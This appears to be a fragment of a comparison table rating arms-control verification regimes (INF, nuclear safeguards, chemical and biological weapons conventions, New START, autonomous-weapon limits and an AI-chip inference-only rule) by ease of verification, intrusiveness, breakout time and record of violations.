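| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | Easy | Easy | High until 2001, with inspectors living at factory gates | Weeks for a test, years for a large force | The United States accused Russia of building a banned missile |
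| Nuclear safeguards | Uranium and plutonium | Fairly easy at declared sites | Hard | High | Months to years | Iraq hid a weapons programme before 1991, and North Korea left and built a bomb |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons and their ingredients | Easy for stockpiles, hard for ingredients | Hard | High on paper, but no challenge inspection in 25 years | Probably weeks to months | Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
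| Biological Weapons Convention | Germs and toxins | Very hard, because germs multiply | Very hard | None | Probably weeks to months | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| New START (expired) | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers | Easy | Easy | Moderate, with visits and data exchanges | Days for bombers, months for submarines, years for silos | Russia stopped sharing data and may have slightly exceeded a limit |
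| Limits on autonomous weapons | Weapons, or the software in them | Easy for weapons, very hard for software | Very hard, unless the ban covers a visible type of weapon | High for software, low for visible features | Minutes to hours for a software update | No verified treaty to judge by |
| Inference-only rule | AI chips and what they compute | Fairly easy for new chips, harder for existing ones | Impossible by sight, but feasible with traffic limits and replay | High, with foreign devices inside the site | Days to months, depending on the networks | No agreement to judge by |
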